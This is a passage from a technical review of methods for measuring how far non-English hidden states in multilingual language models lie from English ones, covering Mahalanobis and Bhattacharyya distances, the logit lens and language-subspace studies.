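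Even a fully documented plot of this kind shows only one of 3,584 directions. In the toy example, both of B's sentences fall at 0, the English mean, on the axis that separates English from A. B's curve would be a single peak in the middle of the English curve, and B would appear to match English perfectly. Projection can shorten distances but cannot lengthen them, so a gap between held-out English and Swahili sentences is real, but the curves can overlap however far apart the languages are in the other directions.

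### Mahalanobis distance

A researcher can keep all the dimensions by assuming a shape for the density, usually a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. It has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the hidden states vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) fits a Gaussian to the vectors at every layer because, of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian makes the fewest further assumptions. Hidden states do not always follow a Gaussian distribution.

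The Mahalanobis distance of a hidden state $h$ from English is its distance from the English mean, measured in units of English spread:

$$d_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_{en})^\top\,\Sigma_{en}^{-1}\,(h-\mu_{en})}$$

In the toy example, the English variance is 2 in the first dimension and 0.125 in the second, so the standard deviations are 1.414 and 0.354. A's mean is 4/1.414 = 2.83 standard deviations from English and B's is 2/0.354 = 5.66. The ranking reverses, and B is now twice as far away as A.

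| Measure of distance from English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 4 | 2 |
| Maximum-margin gap | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Distance between means along one shared SVM direction | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the language mean | 2.83 | 5.66 |

The method comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of finding inputs unlike the data a model learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses it to find unfamiliar texts given to summarisation and translation models, but leaves out the square root in the distance. Half the squared distance, plus a constant, equals the negative logarithm of the Gaussian's density, so ranking sentences by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the English Gaussian.

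Accounting for spread can make a large difference. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used a text-embedding model to turn 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones into vectors, then measured how far each vector lay from the mean of the safe ones. A random toxic text was farther away than a random safe one 73.3% of the time by Euclidean distance and 94.4% by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for spread.

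Their safe texts also formed a shell around the mean, as theory predicts for vectors with 1,024 dimensions. If each dimension varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, 90% of the texts would lie between about 31 and 33 units from the mean, and almost none would lie near it.

The same geometry can hide a difference between languages. In the idealised model with 3,584 dimensions, a typical English sentence lies 59.87 units from the English mean. If the Swahili mean is 4.65 units from the English mean, a typical Swahili sentence lies 60.05 units from the English mean, because the offset between the means is almost at right angles to the sentence's deviation from its own mean. A random Swahili sentence is then farther from the English mean than a random English sentence only 57% of the time, although the best separating plane classifies 99% of the same sentences correctly. The Mahalanobis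 distance of the Swahili mean avoids this problem because averaging removes the deviations of individual sentences. A study should therefore state whether it measured the distance of the language mean or the average distance of the sentences.

### Subtracting a background

The relative Mahalanobis distance removes much of the shared scatter. A second Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, describes a broad background sample, and the score is the difference between two squared distances:

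$$\mathrm{RMD}(h) = (h-\mu_{en})^\top\Sigma_{en}^{-1}(h-\mu_{en}) - (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

A sentence that is odd for reasons unrelated to its language, perhaps because it is mostly numbers, should lie far from both means, so the effect of the oddity largely cancels out. A negative score means the sentence fits English better than it fits the background.

If the two Gaussians have the same covariance $\Sigma$, the squared terms cancel and leave $2h^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_0-\mu_{en})$ plus a constant. This score changes along only one direction, like a linear probe's. Ren and colleagues likewise show that their method reduces to a binary classifier under certain conditions. In the idealised model, with Swahili as the background, the relative score would place a random Swahili sentence farther from English than a random English one more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 57%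 for the plain distance.

Ren and colleagues found a smaller improvement on real texts. They tested whether the distance could pick out CNN and Daily Mail articles for a model trained to summarise BBC articles. An article from the new sources scored higher than a BBC article 65.1% of the time with the plain distance and 82.8% of the time with the relative one. A logistic classifier trained to separate BBC articles from general web text reached 99.7%. But the classifier gave largely overlapping scores to news from other publishers and to forum posts and dialogues, whereas the relative distance placed the other publishers' news between the BBC articles and those other texts. A measure of distance needs this graded ordering, even if a classifier is better at detection.

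The relative distance failed on legal texts given to an English–French translation model. It ranked a legal text as less familiar than a text from the model's own domain only 38.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Ren and colleagues suggest this may be because the legal texts had the highest single-word overlap with the model's training data, at 48.8%. Shared names and loanwords might likewise make some languages look closer to English.

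A background for measuring distance from English could be a mixture of many languages, but the score would then depend on the mixture. If the mixture were mostly European, a Thai sentence could be so far from the background that its relative distance from English would be low.

### Bhattacharyya distance

Mahalanobis distance compares a point with a distribution. Bhattacharyya distance compares two whole distributions, $p$ and $q$, by how much they overlap:

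$$D_B = -\ln \int \sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx$$

The integral is 1 if the distributions are identical, giving a distance of 0. If they do not overlap at all, the integral is 0 and the distance is infinite. For two Gaussians the formula becomes

$$D_B = \tfrac18(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2) + \tfrac12\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_1\det\Sigma_2}}, \qquad \Sigma=\tfrac12(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)$$

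The first term is one eighth of a squared Mahalanobis distance, calculated with the average of the two covariances. The second term grows as the covariances diverge. In one dimension, a language with the same mean as English but three times the standard deviation has a Bhattacharyya distance of 0.26 from English. The Bhattacharyya distance is symmetric, whereas the Mahalanobis distance from the English mean to the Swahili distribution generally differs from the distance from the Swahili mean to the English distribution.

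Most uses of the measure are outside research on multilingual hidden states. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) applies it to text embeddings to measure how removing toxic posts changes the content of online discussion. The paper notes that the general definition does not require Gaussian data and can handle distributions with several peaks. *Cross-Linguistic Rhythmic and Spectral Feature-Based Analysis of Nyishi and Adi* (2026) uses the measure to compare recordings of two languages of north-east India, using two rhythm features in one comparison and four spectral features in another. Even with so few dimensions, the paper adds a small constant to the covariance matrices to keep the calculation numerically stable.

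In the toy example, the size of such a constant changes which language is farther from English, although the constant is meant only to make the calculation possible. Both of A's sentences have 0 as their second coordinate, so A's variance in that dimension is zero and the formula gives an infinite distance. The same happens to B in the first dimension. Adding 0.1 to every variance gives distances of 1.85 for A and 3.03 for B, so B is farther. Adding 1 gives 0.99 for A and 0.53 for B, so A is farther.

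### Estimating covariance from too few sentences

The covariance matrix of a 3,584-dimensional hidden state has about 6.4 million separate entries, but the FLORES test set has only 1,012 sentences per language from which to estimate them. The hidden states of these sentences can vary in at most 1,011 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in the other 2,573. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so any new sentence that differs from English in one of those directions would be infinitely far away.

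Small fitting sets are common. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, including some based on Mahalanobis distance. For three of the four tasks, the fitting set had 1,000 examples. With one vector per example, that gives fewer vectors than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B-chat, one of the models tested.

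Distances can be misleading even when the Gaussian is fitted to more sentences than there are dimensions. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the Gaussian is fitted to 10,000 English sentences. By chance alone, the estimated variances would range from about 0.16 to 2.56, and the distance would exaggerate differences in directions where the estimate is too low. An unseen English sentence would lie about 75 units from the mean, compared with an average of about 60 for the sentences used in the fit. Comparing Swahili sentences with the fitted English sentences would therefore show a large gap even if the two languages had identical distributions. The proper baseline is the distance of held-out English sentences from the mean.

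Shrinkage reduces these errors by pulling the estimated variances toward their average $v$:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma + \lambda\,v\,I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the Euclidean distance in different units. Any value above 0 removes the zero variances. In the toy example, B is farther from English when $\lambda$ is below 0.32, and A is farther when it is above. A published distance is therefore hard to interpret without the amount of shrinkage, just as a margin is hard to interpret without $C$.

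The other common remedy is to use fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most, and the researcher keeps enough of them to cover a chosen share of the variance. This avoids zero variances but can discard the directions that distinguish the languages. In the toy example, the first dimension holds 94% of the English variance, but keeping only that dimension would put B exactly at the English mean.

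### When English forms several clusters

A single Gaussian describes an ellipse-shaped cloud that is densest in the middle. Suppose instead that English news articles cluster around −10 along some direction and English chat messages around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the two groups are equally large, the fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 10. A language whose sentences all lie at 0 would then have a Mahalanobis distance of 0, even though no English sentence lies near 0, while an ordinary English news article would have a distance of about 1.

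*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) found that the assumption of a single cluster does not hold for text-generation models. It treats a change of language as out-of-distribution, for example when a translation model built for Spanish receives Catalan. It also found that detectors sometimes rejected sentences as out-of-distribution even though the model translated them well, and accepted sentences that it translated badly.

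A Gaussian mixture model represents the data as a sum of several Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance. With one Gaussian for news and another for chat, a language at 0 would be 10 standard deviations from both. But each covariance is estimated from only part of the data, which makes the shortage of sentences worse. A kernel density estimate along the same direction would also reveal the two clusters if the bandwidth was not too wide.

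### Scoring other languages against an English Gaussian

It is hard to find studies that fit a density to English alone, in many dimensions, and then rank other languages by their distance from it. Ganguly and colleagues did something similar when they fitted a density model to features of safe English texts and tested it on harmful texts in more than 14 languages. But they aimed to detect harm, and according to their protocol, the safe texts used for comparison came from the same English collection. A detector that flagged every text not in English would therefore also have scored well.

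Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, fitted one Gaussian to each of nine languages, including English. They wanted to know whether models process other languages by way of a dominant one. They used 100 parallel sentences per language and two models, mGPT and BLOOM, with 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters. At each layer they represented every word as one vector, ran PCA on all nine languages together, and kept enough components to cover 98% of the variance. For each word they then calculated the probability that it belonged to English:

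$$P(\text{English}\mid h) = \frac{p_{en}(h)}{\sum_{L} p_L(h)}$$

Here $p_L$ is the density of the Gaussian for language $L$, and the sum runs over all nine languages. This probability, averaged over the words of another language, indicates how English-like that language is.

In the middle layers of one of the models, the mixture assigned at most 4.8% of any other language's words to English, but between 15% and 35% of them to Hindi. Shani and Basirat conclude that there is little evidence of a single dominant language. They suggest that the Hindi result may come from the script, especially its punctuation, or from the training data.

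Another possible explanation is that Hindi has a wider Gaussian than the other languages. For example, a word might lie 5 units from an English mean with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 units from a Hindi mean with a standard deviation of 3. Hindi is twice as far away, but its density at the word is more than 300 times higher because the English curve falls off much faster. Words that fit no language well therefore tend to be assigned to a language with a wide Gaussian. The highest shares assigned to Hindi came from Czech and Icelandic, the two languages absent from the models' training data, which is consistent with this explanation. The probabilities for each word must also add up to 1, so a high probability for English means only that English fits better than the other eight languages, not that the word lies close to English.

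Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested this approach on 21 models and ten languages in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They measured the share of tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own. The highest share in any layer was 90% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for BLOOM-7.1B, which would suggest that these models hardly distinguish between languages. For XGLM-4.5B, another multilingual model, it was only 3%.

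The difference came largely from PCA. In every model with a high share, two components covered 98% of the variance at that layer, whether the hidden states had 1,024 dimensions or 5,120. Models with a low share needed at least 20 components, and XGLM-4.5B needed 1,702. At the layers with high shares, Holmström and colleagues found that linear probes trained on the retained components identified the language no better than chance, while probes trained on the discarded directions were 96% to 99% accurate. If ten languages looked identical, a token would fit one of the other nine best 90% of the time by chance, which is exactly the share found for Qwen3-8B.

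Holmström and colleagues attribute the problem to anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to lie within a narrow cone. In their models, the average cosine similarity between random hidden states was between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers where the languages overlapped most. Lowering the PCA threshold to 90% of the variance did not remove the split between the two groups of models. The BLOOM model that Shani and Basirat used is in the size range where the collapse to two components occurred, so part of the overlap they found in its middle layers may have the same cause. A Mahalanobis distance from English in those two dimensions would also make every language look close to English. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the number of components and the average cosine similarity alongside any such score.

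## The case that distance from English marks weaker processing

A model that learns mostly from English text should process English best. It could use the same processing for other languages if its early layers converted a Swahili sentence, for example, into hidden states much like those of its English translation. The middle layers would work on those hidden states, and the last layers would turn the result back into Swahili. If the early layers fell short, the middle layers would receive hidden states unlike the ones they had learned to handle, and the answer would be worse. Li and colleagues therefore take distance from English in the middle layers as a measure of how far this conversion fell short.

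The argument holds only if languages converge near English in the middle layers and models do worse on text that stays farther away. The evidence for this convergence is much stronger than the evidence that it affects performance.

### Reading words out of the middle layers

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model predicts the next token by turning the dot products of its final hidden state with each token's output vector $u_t$, known as logits, into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the hidden state after an earlier layer $l$, once that state has gone through the model's final normalisation:

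$$p_l(t) = \frac{e^{\,u_t\cdot h^{(l)}}}{\sum_s e^{\,u_s\cdot h^{(l)}}}$$

The result is the prediction that the model would make if its remaining layers added nothing.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to three sizes of Llama-2. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could read off the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation at every layer. A typical prompt contained no English and listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word, such as *fleur*, for the model to translate.

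In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the hidden states went through three phases:

| Layers | Prediction under the logit lens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Almost uniform over the vocabulary | About 14 bits out of a possible 15 |
| 41–70 | The English word, here "flower" | 1–2 bits |
| 71–80 | The correct Chinese word | Low |

When the model only had to repeat a word, English also came first for German, French and Russian, but Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's vocabulary may explain the difference. All of their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. Part of English's lead may therefore come from having more whole-word tokens.

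### Near an English word is not the same as in English

A high probability for "flower" shows that the hidden state has a larger dot product with the output vector for "flower" than with the one for the Chinese word, but the model may not have translated *fleur* into English.

Suppose that hidden states have three dimensions, one for the concept of a flower, one for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and one that no output vector uses. Let the output vector for "flower" be (2, −1, 0) and the one for the Chinese word be (1, 1, 0). A hidden state of (3, 0, 5) is neutral on the language dimension, but the two words score 6 and 3. If these were the only tokens, the logit lens would give "flower" a probability of 95%. The English word scores higher because its output vector has a larger concept component, perhaps because the word appeared far more often in the training data.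 The 5 in the third dimension affects neither score, although later layers could still use it, for example as a record that the answer should be in Chinese.

Wendler and colleagues found that Llama-2's hidden states lie mostly in directions that matter little for the next token. They measured how closely a hidden state points toward the output vectors in general, relative to how closely those vectors point toward each other. The figure stayed near 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30%. They concluded that the middle layers process concepts, which are held in a region closer to English than to other languages.

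The English phase could mean either that the model translates into English and works in English, or that it uses a shared space of concepts that leans toward English because English dominates its training.

### Evidence on the two readings

If the lean toward English comes from the training data, a different mixture of languages should change it. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared two English-dominated models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, with the Chinese-dominated Baichuan-2 and the more balanced BLOOM. In all four models, the cosine similarity of translations rose above 0.8 for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese news sentences, and in the middle layers it clearly exceeded the similarity of unrelated sentences.

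Under the logit lens, however, the models leaned toward different languages. When Llama-3 read Chinese, its hidden states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next token than to the Chinese token itself. Baichuan-2 leaned toward Chinese even when it read English. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Translation into a dominant language could explain the results for Baichuan-2 and the Llama models, but BLOOM's translations also converge, even though it has no dominant language to translate into.

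Hidden states can also lie near English words when the input isn't a human language. At the commas in Python lists, the hidden states in Llama-2's middle layers were closer to "and" than to the item that came next. When an image model processed plain patches of colour, the nearest token was the English name of the colour up to about 20% of the time. Describing these hidden states as close to English labels is more natural than saying that the models translate Python and pictures into English.

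Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for the stronger, English-centred reading. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared under the logit lens before the model produced the word. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model with the most training languages. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they seldom did for words such as articles and prepositions.

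They also found that vectors built from English sentences steered the topic of non-English text better than vectors built in the target language. They reason that a neutral space would favour no language. The result counts against a perfectly neutral space, but not against one that leans toward English. English vectors may also work better because the models represent English words more reliably. In another test, the researchers blended the hidden states for the same fact in two languages. Accuracy generally stayed between the models' levels in the two languages, as expected if language and content are largely separate parts of the hidden state.

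Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the separation by copying hidden states from one run of Llama-2 7B into another. The first prompt asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the second for "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers replaced the last token's hidden state in the second run with the one from the first, at a single layer each time. The answer depended on the layer:

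- In layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese.
- In layers 12 to 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian.
- In the layers after that, it answered "book" in Italian.

The hidden state therefore encoded the output language before the concept. Llama-2's English phase begins around the middle of its 32 layers, when the output language is already encoded. This fits poorly with the idea that the model first finds an answer in English and only then selects the language to translate it into.

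In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for one concept across prompts in five input languages and inserted the average into the French–Chinese prompt. The correct Chinese word became more probable than with a single source prompt. If Llama-2 had a separate translation routine for each pair of languages, averaging should have disrupted the translation. But the result doesn't exclude an English intermediate step, because averaging would also work if the model had already converted all five words to the same English-like form.

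English words under the lens may partly reflect a default output language rather than a translated concept. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) follows a model as it translates from English into other languages. When the target was Norwegian Nynorsk, the combined probability of English function words, which carry little content, rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 0.10 or less until layer 24. Copying hidden states between runs showed similar timing. The paper interprets the middle-layer change as a default to English and other high-resource languages in Latin script.

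Other methods of reading the same hidden states find less English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* compares the logit lens with a tuned lens, which first learns to map each layer's hidden state to the final one, and with a Gaussian mixture that has one component per language. The logit lens gave the most probability to English, while the tuned lens and the mixture favoured the language of the task. For Llama-3.1, the gap between the mixture and the logit lens was especially large in the third quarter of the layers. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the final, non-English word, which could erase any English phase. Nobody has an independent record of a model's internal language to check these methods against.

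Overall, the evidence favours a shared space that leans toward the main training language over literal translation into English. That weakens the case for using distance from English as a measure of processing quality. English hidden states would be near, but not exactly at, the region text needs to reach, so the middle layers could represent a sentence's full meaning even if its hidden states were some way from those of its English translation.

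### Blocking the route to the shared space

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* comes closest to directly testing whether it matters that a language joins the others in the middle layers, where languages come together. In Llama-3 8B, Dutch and Italian stay close to English throughout the model, while Japanese and Korean do not fully join the other languages even in the middle layers.

A layer's feed-forward network outputs a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. For each language, Tezuka and Inoue looked for neurons in layers 1 to 20 whose vectors bring hidden states closer to the centre of the shared space, which they defined as the average of English and the other language. They then set the activations of the top 1,000 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, to zero. The table shows the effect on factual questions that the model had originally answered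 with a score above 0.5. The score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Language | Original score | Transfer neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Korean | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

These neurons clearly matter for answering questions, but the pattern of losses across languages fits poorly with the weaker-processing view. Japanese and Korean lost the least, though they start farthest from English and should have lost the most if scores fell because text was left far from English. Llama-3 may handle these two languages partly outside the shared space. The neurons may also have other functions that Dutch and Italian depend on. Because the definition of the shared centre includes English, the experiment cannot show whether that centre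 is English or neutral.

### Mathematical reasoning in eleven languages

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, connect similarity to English with whether a model answers correctly. They gave 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages to three versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They made each model reason in the language of the problem, cut the written reasoning off at 10% intervals, and asked for an answer each time.

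A correct answer before the solution appears in the text suggests that the model worked it out internally. If $a(r)$ is the share of problems solved with a fraction $r$ of the reasoning visible, and $g(r)$ is the share of those solved problems in which the answer is already written down, the latent reasoning score is

$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1-g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

For the largest model, the score was 0.53 in English, 0.51 in Russian, 0.46 in Thai and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. Some of this reflects memorized answers. When the researchers changed one number in problems this model had solved without written reasoning, it still gave the old answer to 32% of them in English and 37% in Swahili, although about a tenth of the edits had left the correct answer unchanged.

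Liu and colleagues then took the hidden state at the end of each partial solution and calculated its cosine similarity to the hidden state for the same problem in English. High-resource languages were the most similar, including Chinese and Russian, which do not use the Latin script. Japanese and Telugu were less similar. The relation to correctness depended on the language:

- German was close to English whether or not the model solved the problem, with only a small gap that opened as the reasoning went on.
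- Thai was closer to English on the problems that the model solved.
- Swahili was less similar to English on solved and unsolved problems alike, and relatively more similar to other languages.

The weaker-processing view predicts the Thai result. The German result also fits, if German text nearly always reaches the shared space and the errors have other causes. The Swahili result is harder to explain, because the model solved some problems from hidden states that remained far from English.

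The direction of cause is also unclear for Thai. The model wrote the solutions that the hidden states come from, so the texts are not exact translations of each other. A correct Thai solution is likely to contain the same steps and numbers as a correct English one, while a wrong solution differs. Correct reasoning could therefore cause the similarity to English, rather than result from it. The researchers raise this possibility, and the German results are evidence against it for high-resource languages, but the Thai results don't rule it out.

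They also used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct answer through the layers. The answer is a number written the same way in every language, so this test doesn't depend on English words. Within each model, the rank changed in much the same way in all eleven languages, so the layers seem to play similar roles across languages, even where accuracy is lower.

### Comparing the arrangement of tokens

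An average over a sentence's tokens discards how the tokens relate to each other. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, compare these relations directly. For each pair of tokens in a sentence, they calculate a similarity from the Euclidean distance between the hidden states:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\|h_i-h_j\|}$$

They then connect all the tokens into a tree, choosing the links with the highest total similarity. The distance between an English sentence and its translation is the smallest number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one tree into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer sentence. It depends only on the shapes of the trees, not on which tokens they contain.

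The study used 997 FLORES+ sentences. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian formed a group relatively close to English. The three low-resource languages, Aranese (a Romance language of the Pyrenees), Guarani (from South America) and Jinghpaw, lay farther away. However, cosine similarity to English was close to 0.9 in the middle layers for every language. On the weaker-processing view, this suggests that a text's representation can be in roughly the right region while its parts are poorly arranged.

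However, token counts limit how small the tree distance can be. If an English sentence has $m$ tokens and its translation has a larger number $n$, converting one tree into the other takes at least $n-m$ insertions, so the distance can't be less than $(n-m)/n$. Low-resource languages break into more tokens, which raises this minimum. The table shows the approximate minimum for Gemma 3 4B, calculated from the average sentence lengths that Sakajo and colleagues report.

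| Language | Average tokens | Minimum tree distance from English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | – |
| Chinese | 29 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 31 | 0.12 |
| Japanese | 32 | 0.17 |
| German | 35 | 0.23 |
| Aranese | 46 | 0.41 |
| Guarani | 51 | 0.47 |
| Jinghpaw | 55 | 0.51 |

Sentence length alone reproduces the two groups and the order the study found among the low-resource languages, with Aranese closest to English and Jinghpaw farthest. In Olmo 3 7B, a model trained mainly on English, all the other languages were about equally far from English, so the two groups did not appear. The multilingual models do show the groups, and the paper reports longer token sequences for low-resource languages in those models. Jinghpaw's distance may also reflect the translation errors that Taguchi and colleagues found in its FLORES sentences.

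Text that breaks into many tokens may well be harder for a model to process, but in that case the tree distance would add little to a simple token count. Aranese also shows that a language in the distant group can still be fairly accessible to a model. Qwen3 8B scored 19.5 when translating Aranese into English on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. That is not far below its 22.3 for Japanese, while Guarani scored 5.4. Comparing only translations with the same number of tokens as the English would show whether the arrangement of the tokens adds anything to the distance.

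## The case that most of the distance is a removable mark of language identity

A hidden state has to carry both the meaning of a text and its language, since a model needs both to predict the next word. On the view set out here, the two simply add up:

$$h_L(x) = m(x) + o_L + r_L(x)$$

The vector $m(x)$ depends only on what the sentence means, $o_L$ is the same for every sentence in language $L$, and $r_L(x)$ is the remainder. If the remainder is small, subtracting each language's mean vector makes the representations of different languages largely coincide. Distance from English would then mostly reflect which language a text is in, and a large distance would not imply that the model processes that language poorly.

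The idea goes back to multilingual BERT, an early multilingual model. Pires and colleagues (2019) found that subtracting the average difference between two languages made it easier to match sentences with their translations. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, suggested that this works because function words such as "the" appear in most sentences of a language and dominate its average, while the words that carry the meaning vary and largely cancel out. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) also reports that subtraction led to a large improvement in matching translations. It helped much less with judging the quality of a translation, which depends on finer differences in meaning.

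The mark of language can be almost as large as a difference in meaning. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) compared sentences from FLORES+ in 18 languages. The average cosine distance between a sentence and its translation was 85.6% of the distance between two sentences in the same language with different meanings.

### Subspaces for 88 languages

The main support for this view comes from Chang and colleagues, who ran web text in 88 languages through XLM-R, a model trained to fill in masked tokens in 100 languages. For each language and layer, they computed the mean hidden state and the directions along which the hidden states varied most. A median of 335 of the 768 directions was enough to cover most of the variance. The language's subspace is the flat region that passes through the mean and extends along these directions.

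Projecting a hidden state $x$ onto the subspace of language $B$ keeps only its variation along $B$'s directions, which are the columns of $V_B$:

$$\mathrm{Proj}_B(x) = V_B V_B^\top (x-\mu_B) + \mu_B$$

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, meaning varies along the horizontal axis, and English lies at height 0 and Swahili at height 5. Projecting the Swahili state (3, 5) onto the English subspace gives (3, 0), which keeps the meaning but removes the information about language. If we first shift the English subspace up to pass through the Swahili mean, the projection leaves (3, 5) unchanged.

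Chang and colleagues did both kinds of projection in XLM-R and measured the effect on perplexity, which is the inverse of the probability the model assigns to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. Higher perplexity means worse predictions.

- Projecting a language onto its own subspace raised perplexity only slightly, although it discarded more than half of the dimensions.
- Projecting it onto another language's subspace raised perplexity substantially.
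- Projecting it onto another language's subspace after moving that subspace to the text's own mean did much less damage. In the middle layers, perplexity was only moderately higher than with the language's own subspace.

The wrong position, rather than the wrong directions, therefore caused most of the damage in the second case. The difference between the second and third cases tended to widen in deeper layers.

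A second test compared the subspaces directly, ignoring their means. If $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the covariance matrices of two languages and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K_A^{-1}K_B$, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i (\ln \lambda_i)^2}$$

The distance between two languages' subspaces is zero when the languages vary by the same amount in every direction. To interpret the distances, Chang and colleagues rotated or stretched each language's subspace and measured its distance from the original. In layers 6 to 11, the average distance between languages was equivalent to rotating a subspace by less than five degrees or stretching it by a factor of less than 1.6. For Spanish and Chinese in layer 8, the distance was equivalent to a rotation of two degrees or a stretch by a factor of 1.53.

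The five-degree rotation and the scaling of 1.6 are two ways of describing the same distance. A scaling of 1.6 makes the spread in each direction 60% wider or 38% narrower, so the mean-centred subspaces are similar, but less alike than the angle suggests. The measure is very sensitive to small rotations when variance is uneven across directions. If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, rotating the pair by five degrees produces the same distance as scaling both by 1.52.

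### Shifting a language's mean changes the predicted words

If the offset encodes the language of the text, shifting hidden states by the difference between two languages' means should change the language of the predictions. Chang and colleagues added $\mu_B-\mu_A$ to the hidden states for text in language $A$, one layer at a time, and checked which language's vocabulary the predicted tokens came from. They excluded 945 tokens that nearly all the languages share, such as punctuation and numbers.

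Without any change, 75% of the predictions were tokens of the original language and 10% were tokens of the target language, mostly because vocabularies overlap. Shifting the mean alone raised the target's share substantially. Shifting and projecting together raised it to 47% and cut the original language's share to 21%. A random prediction would fall in any given language's vocabulary 5.4% of the time. The target's share includes any token that belongs to the target language, whether or not it is the right word.

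Projection without a shift had about as much effect as the shift alone. Projection replaces the variation that the target language lacks with a constant, so languages differ in how their representations vary as well as in where they lie. A fixed offset does not capture the difference in variation.

Other information in the hidden states was largely independent of language. Chang and colleagues found that, along the directions that best separate nouns, verbs and adjectives, words grouped by part of speech whatever their language. The directions that best separate languages were also stable, with languages arranged in nearly the same way along them from layer 5 to layer 9. The middle layers thus seem to leave the mark of language unchanged while they process other information.

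These experiments cover one model with 270 million parameters. Of the 88 languages, 52 are Indo-European and two are African. Chang and colleagues warn that this narrow selection may make languages look more alike than they are.

### The offset's share of the distance

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, ran the words for 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "dog", in 135 languages through the half of Meta's translation model NLLB-200 that reads the source text. The study then divided the total variance of the resulting vectors into a part for the concept, a part for the language and a remainder.

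| Input | Concept | Language offset | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| The word inside an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

The concept part is the same for a word and its translation, so only the offset and the remainder contribute to the distance between them. By the identity for parallel text given at the start, the offset accounts for 25.7/(25.7 + 29.6), or 46%, of the average squared distance between translations when the words stand alone, and 11% when they are inside an English sentence. In this model, the offset is a large part of the distance but not most of it.

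The remaining distance may reflect differences between languages rather than a fault in the model, because some words do not match exactly. English "bark" means both the covering of a tree and the sound a dog makes, and pronouns mark different distinctions in different languages. The offset also depends on context, since surrounding a foreign word with English reduced the offset's share of the variance almost sevenfold.

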